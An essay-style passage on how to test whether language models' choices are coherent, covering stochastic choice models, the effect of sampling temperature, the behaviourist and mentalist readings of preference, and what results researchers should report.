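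Larger menus can help distinguish the two choosers. When offered all three options, the chooser with two orders never picks b, while the coin-tosser picks it a third of the time. But this test assumes that a chooser uses the same orders, with the same probabilities, for pairs and for the larger menu. That assumption may fail for language models, because Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third option often changed the odds between the other two. Asking the model for a complete ranking doesn't solve the problem either, because any such ranking is transitive.

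A researcher could instead ask all the questions in one conversation and see which answers tend to occur together. The earlier answers then become part of the prompt for the later ones. If each answer is a single letter, the first choice can affect the second only through that letter. The model has nowhere else to keep a preference order it drew at the start.

The researcher could write the first answer into the conversation herself. If the text were identical, the probabilities for the second answer would be the same as if the model had produced the first one. If the model chooses a over b and then b over c in most conversations, this shows that its later answers fit the earlier ones, but not that an order among the options existed before the first answer.

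Written reasoning can carry more from one question to the next. If a model writes that avoiding losses matters most, that statement can guide all the later choices as long as it stays in the conversation. The researcher can remove it or replace it with a different priority and see whether the later choices change together. If they do, that would show that the priority matters, although a model told to follow a priority may behave differently from one that arrived at it unprompted.

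### As if, or because

Chawla and colleagues write in a footnote that language models behave "as if" preference orderings generated their choices, and that this isn't meant to imply a mechanism. But they also suggest an explanation, which they call the "parliament of thoughts". Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators, so one model may contain many perspectives. The fit of their mixture does not establish this causal explanation.

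The random preference mixture can't literally describe how a language model gives a direct, one-token answer, because it assumes that the chooser draws a preference order before choosing, while the model's only random draw comes after the network has computed the logits. The network might still calculate several rankings and blend them into one probability, but that isn't the same as drawing one of them. When a model reasons before answering, sampling the opening words could serve as the draw.

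Philosophers have long had the same disagreement about people. Keeling and Street describe behaviourist and mentalist interpretations of decision theory. On the behaviourist interpretation, common in economics, utilities and degrees of confidence summarise choices. Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. A behaviourist needs no further evidence that she has these utilities. For a language model, the evidence would be that its choices satisfy the axioms across many prompts and that the fitted utilities predict new choices.

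On the mentalist interpretation, utilities and degrees of confidence are real mental states that cause behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it in this sense. Many of these researchers want to build honest models and recognise that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person. Similarly, a model could make coherent investment choices by imitating text written by a coherent investor. A behaviourist would say that such a model has preferences, but a mentalist would want to know what produced the choices.

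Researchers have to look inside the model to answer that. Keeling and Street discuss studies in which a second network, trained on a language model's internal activity, distinguished true statements from false ones better than chance. They think this makes belief-like states more plausible but does not establish them, because some other state might correlate with truth. The corresponding evidence for a preference would be an internal quantity that keeps tracking an option's utility when the option's wording, label and position change. A stronger test would be to alter that quantity and check whether the model's choices change as the fitted utilities predict.

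Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, one of them close to indifference to risk, and its choices matched both targets closely. This shows that developers can install a pattern of choice. But the training specified target odds for the answers themselves, so we can't tell from this success whether the model now has an internal state that resembles an attitude to risk. A more informative test would be whether the pattern carries over to tasks unlike those in training, such as giving advice about insurance.

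A mentalist also needs a rule that connects token probabilities to mental states. Keeling and Street consider several for confidence and reject them all. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with 70 per cent probability and "probably" with 12 per cent. Each word expresses a degree of confidence and has its own probability, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one number. Experiments on preference avoid the problem by allowing only the answers A and B. But this also excludes answers such as "either" or "it depends", which might have shown that the model had no settled preference.

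With people, we can also get evidence by asking which choices they stand by, as Savage did with his own. Keeling and Street set aside similar reports from language models because the models learned to imitate human language, including the way people talk about their own minds. They leave open whether such reports could count as evidence in the right circumstances.

Asking people what they stand by matters because a failure to follow a standard has two possible causes. Helzner borrows the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between commitment to a standard and performance relative to it. Someone committed to the rules of arithmetic still makes mistakes in addition. People who violate expected utility theory may be committed to it but perform badly, or may not be committed to it at all. Helzner's sensitivity measures performance assuming that the commitment exists, so it is hard to use as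 evidence for the commitment.

To estimate how much people lose by their choices, economists have to say which choices are errors, and a model that predicts well may not identify them. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, concludes that tremble models and models with random errors can support coherent statements about what people ought to choose, but random preference models cannot. This is because nothing counts as an error in a pure random preference model. Monroe also finds that the parts of a stochastic model unrelated to preference tend to influence welfare estimates more than the preferences do.

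### Comparing models with each other and with people

A model with larger logit gaps looks more consistent at a temperature of 1, whether or not its preferences are more coherent. For example, a researcher might ask once about each pair of the options a, b and c, which have equally spaced utilities.

| Logit gap between neighbouring options | Chooses the better neighbour | Changes its answer when asked again | Three answers form a cycle |
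|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 0.4% |

Both rows describe the same transitive order. Only the size of the gaps differs.

Real models differ by more than this. Buchanan and Foster estimate that k is 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. If two portfolios differ by two units of fitted utility, Gemma chooses the better one 95 per cent of the time and Llama 52 per cent. Yet Llama's transitivity score, which uses only the direction of each preference, was slightly higher than Gemma's. The score shows that Llama's preferences are weak but not disordered, though the small difference doesn't show that Llama is more coherent than Gemma. Someone who collected only one answer per pair would think Llama much less coherent. At a temperature of about 0.026, Llama's choices would depend on its fitted utilities as sharply as Gemma's do at a temperature of 1.

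The same point applies to the larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, which had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Stronger preferences alone would mean fewer cycles in sampled answers, so a comparison of coherence should control for preference strength.

The sensitivity also depends on which consequences the experiment includes. As in any Fechner model, choices reveal only the ratio of utility to noise, so Helzner has to fix a scale for utility before he can interpret a sensitivity. He assigns 0 to the worst possible consequence and 1 to the best. Suppose the utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds. On Helzner's scale the sensitivity is 10. If the experimenter adds a disastrous consequence with a utility of −90, the sensitivity becomes 100, although the chooser would make all the original choices exactly as before.

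For this reason, Helzner supports comparing estimates only within one design, with the same consequences, method and fitted model. At a temperature of 0, he estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sensitivity at 71 on insurance claims and 85 on gambles. The higher estimate does not mean that Claude followed expected utility more closely on gambles. Before it was fitted to the choices, his model implied a typical difference in expected utility between the best and worst options on a menu of about 0.19 for claims and 0.11 for gambles. Multiplying these differences by the sensitivities gives log-odds of roughly 13 for claims and 9 for gambles, which reverses the order.

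Even within one design, low sensitivity has several possible explanations. Helzner notes that the chooser may be maximising something other than expected utility, following a different rule of random choice or changing preferences during the session. He reports an 82 per cent probability that GPT-4o's sensitivity on insurance claims falls faster with temperature than Claude's, but declines to rank the two models by rationality.

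A claim that a language model is as noisy as people, or less so, also means little without the temperature, which experimenters can set for a model but not for a person. A model with a logit gap of 3 between two options changes its answer on 9 per cent of repetitions at a temperature of 1 and on 30 per cent at a temperature of 2. At 1.38 it changes its answer 18.4 per cent of the time, the rate that Loomes and Sugden found in their experiment.

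Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human answers about whom a runaway car should hit and found an effective number of 2.57 rankings, compared with 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. But the human answers came from an existing crowdsourced data set, so the different rankings may belong to different people who each have only one. A fair comparison would need repeated answers from the same individuals.

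### What to report

A reader can't interpret a claim about a language model's consistency without knowing:

- the core theory and the stochastic specification, including how the researcher fixed the scale of utility
- the temperature and any truncation of the sampling, and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the wordings and option orders, and whether the researcher pooled them before or after testing the axiom
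- the number of answers to each prompt (or the logits) and the share of invalid answers
- the verdict under each of the rival specifications

Apesteguia and Ballester show how to set out the results of several specifications side by side. For each model, they calculate the largest share of the data that it could have produced, with no restriction on the rest. These are their results for the pooled lottery choices of 87 people:

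| Model | Largest share it can explain |
|---|---|
| One ranking, no error | 51% |
| One ranking with a tremble | 68% |
| Strict utility | 74% |
| Random preference, with varying risk aversion | 78% |

The pair of lotteries that a model predicts worst determines its share. Without error, the ranking requires everyone to choose the higher-ranked option, but only 51 per cent of choices in the worst pair went to that option. With a tremble probability of 0.51, the model predicts that 74.5 per cent of choices in every pair will go to the higher-ranked option, so its share is 51 divided by 74.5, or 68 per cent. Random preference has a modest lead over strict utility, and some of its success may come from differences in taste among the 87 people.

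A test of an axiom needs a similar table. Suppose a language model faces a common ratio problem and chooses the safer lottery 85 per cent of the time. After the researcher divides both winning probabilities by four, expected utility theory would receive these verdicts:

| Safer choices in the scaled-down problem | Tremble | Strict utility | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | compatible | rejected | compatible |
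| 61% | rejected | compatible | rejected |
| 40% | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Only a result like the one in the bottom row counts against expected utility no matter which specification is right. For the other two, the researcher should report that the conclusion depends on the specification, unless separate evidence, such as the model's choices between dominated options, favours one specification.

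Forcing a decision about which theory each person follows can make welfare estimates less accurate. Monroe studied a hypothetical population in which some people follow expected utility theory and others follow rank-dependent utility. An analyst who first tried to classify each person estimated their welfare less accurately, on average, than one who assumed that everyone followed rank-dependent utility. Classification errors were frequent enough, and distorted the estimates enough, to outweigh the benefit of using the right theory for the people classified correctly.
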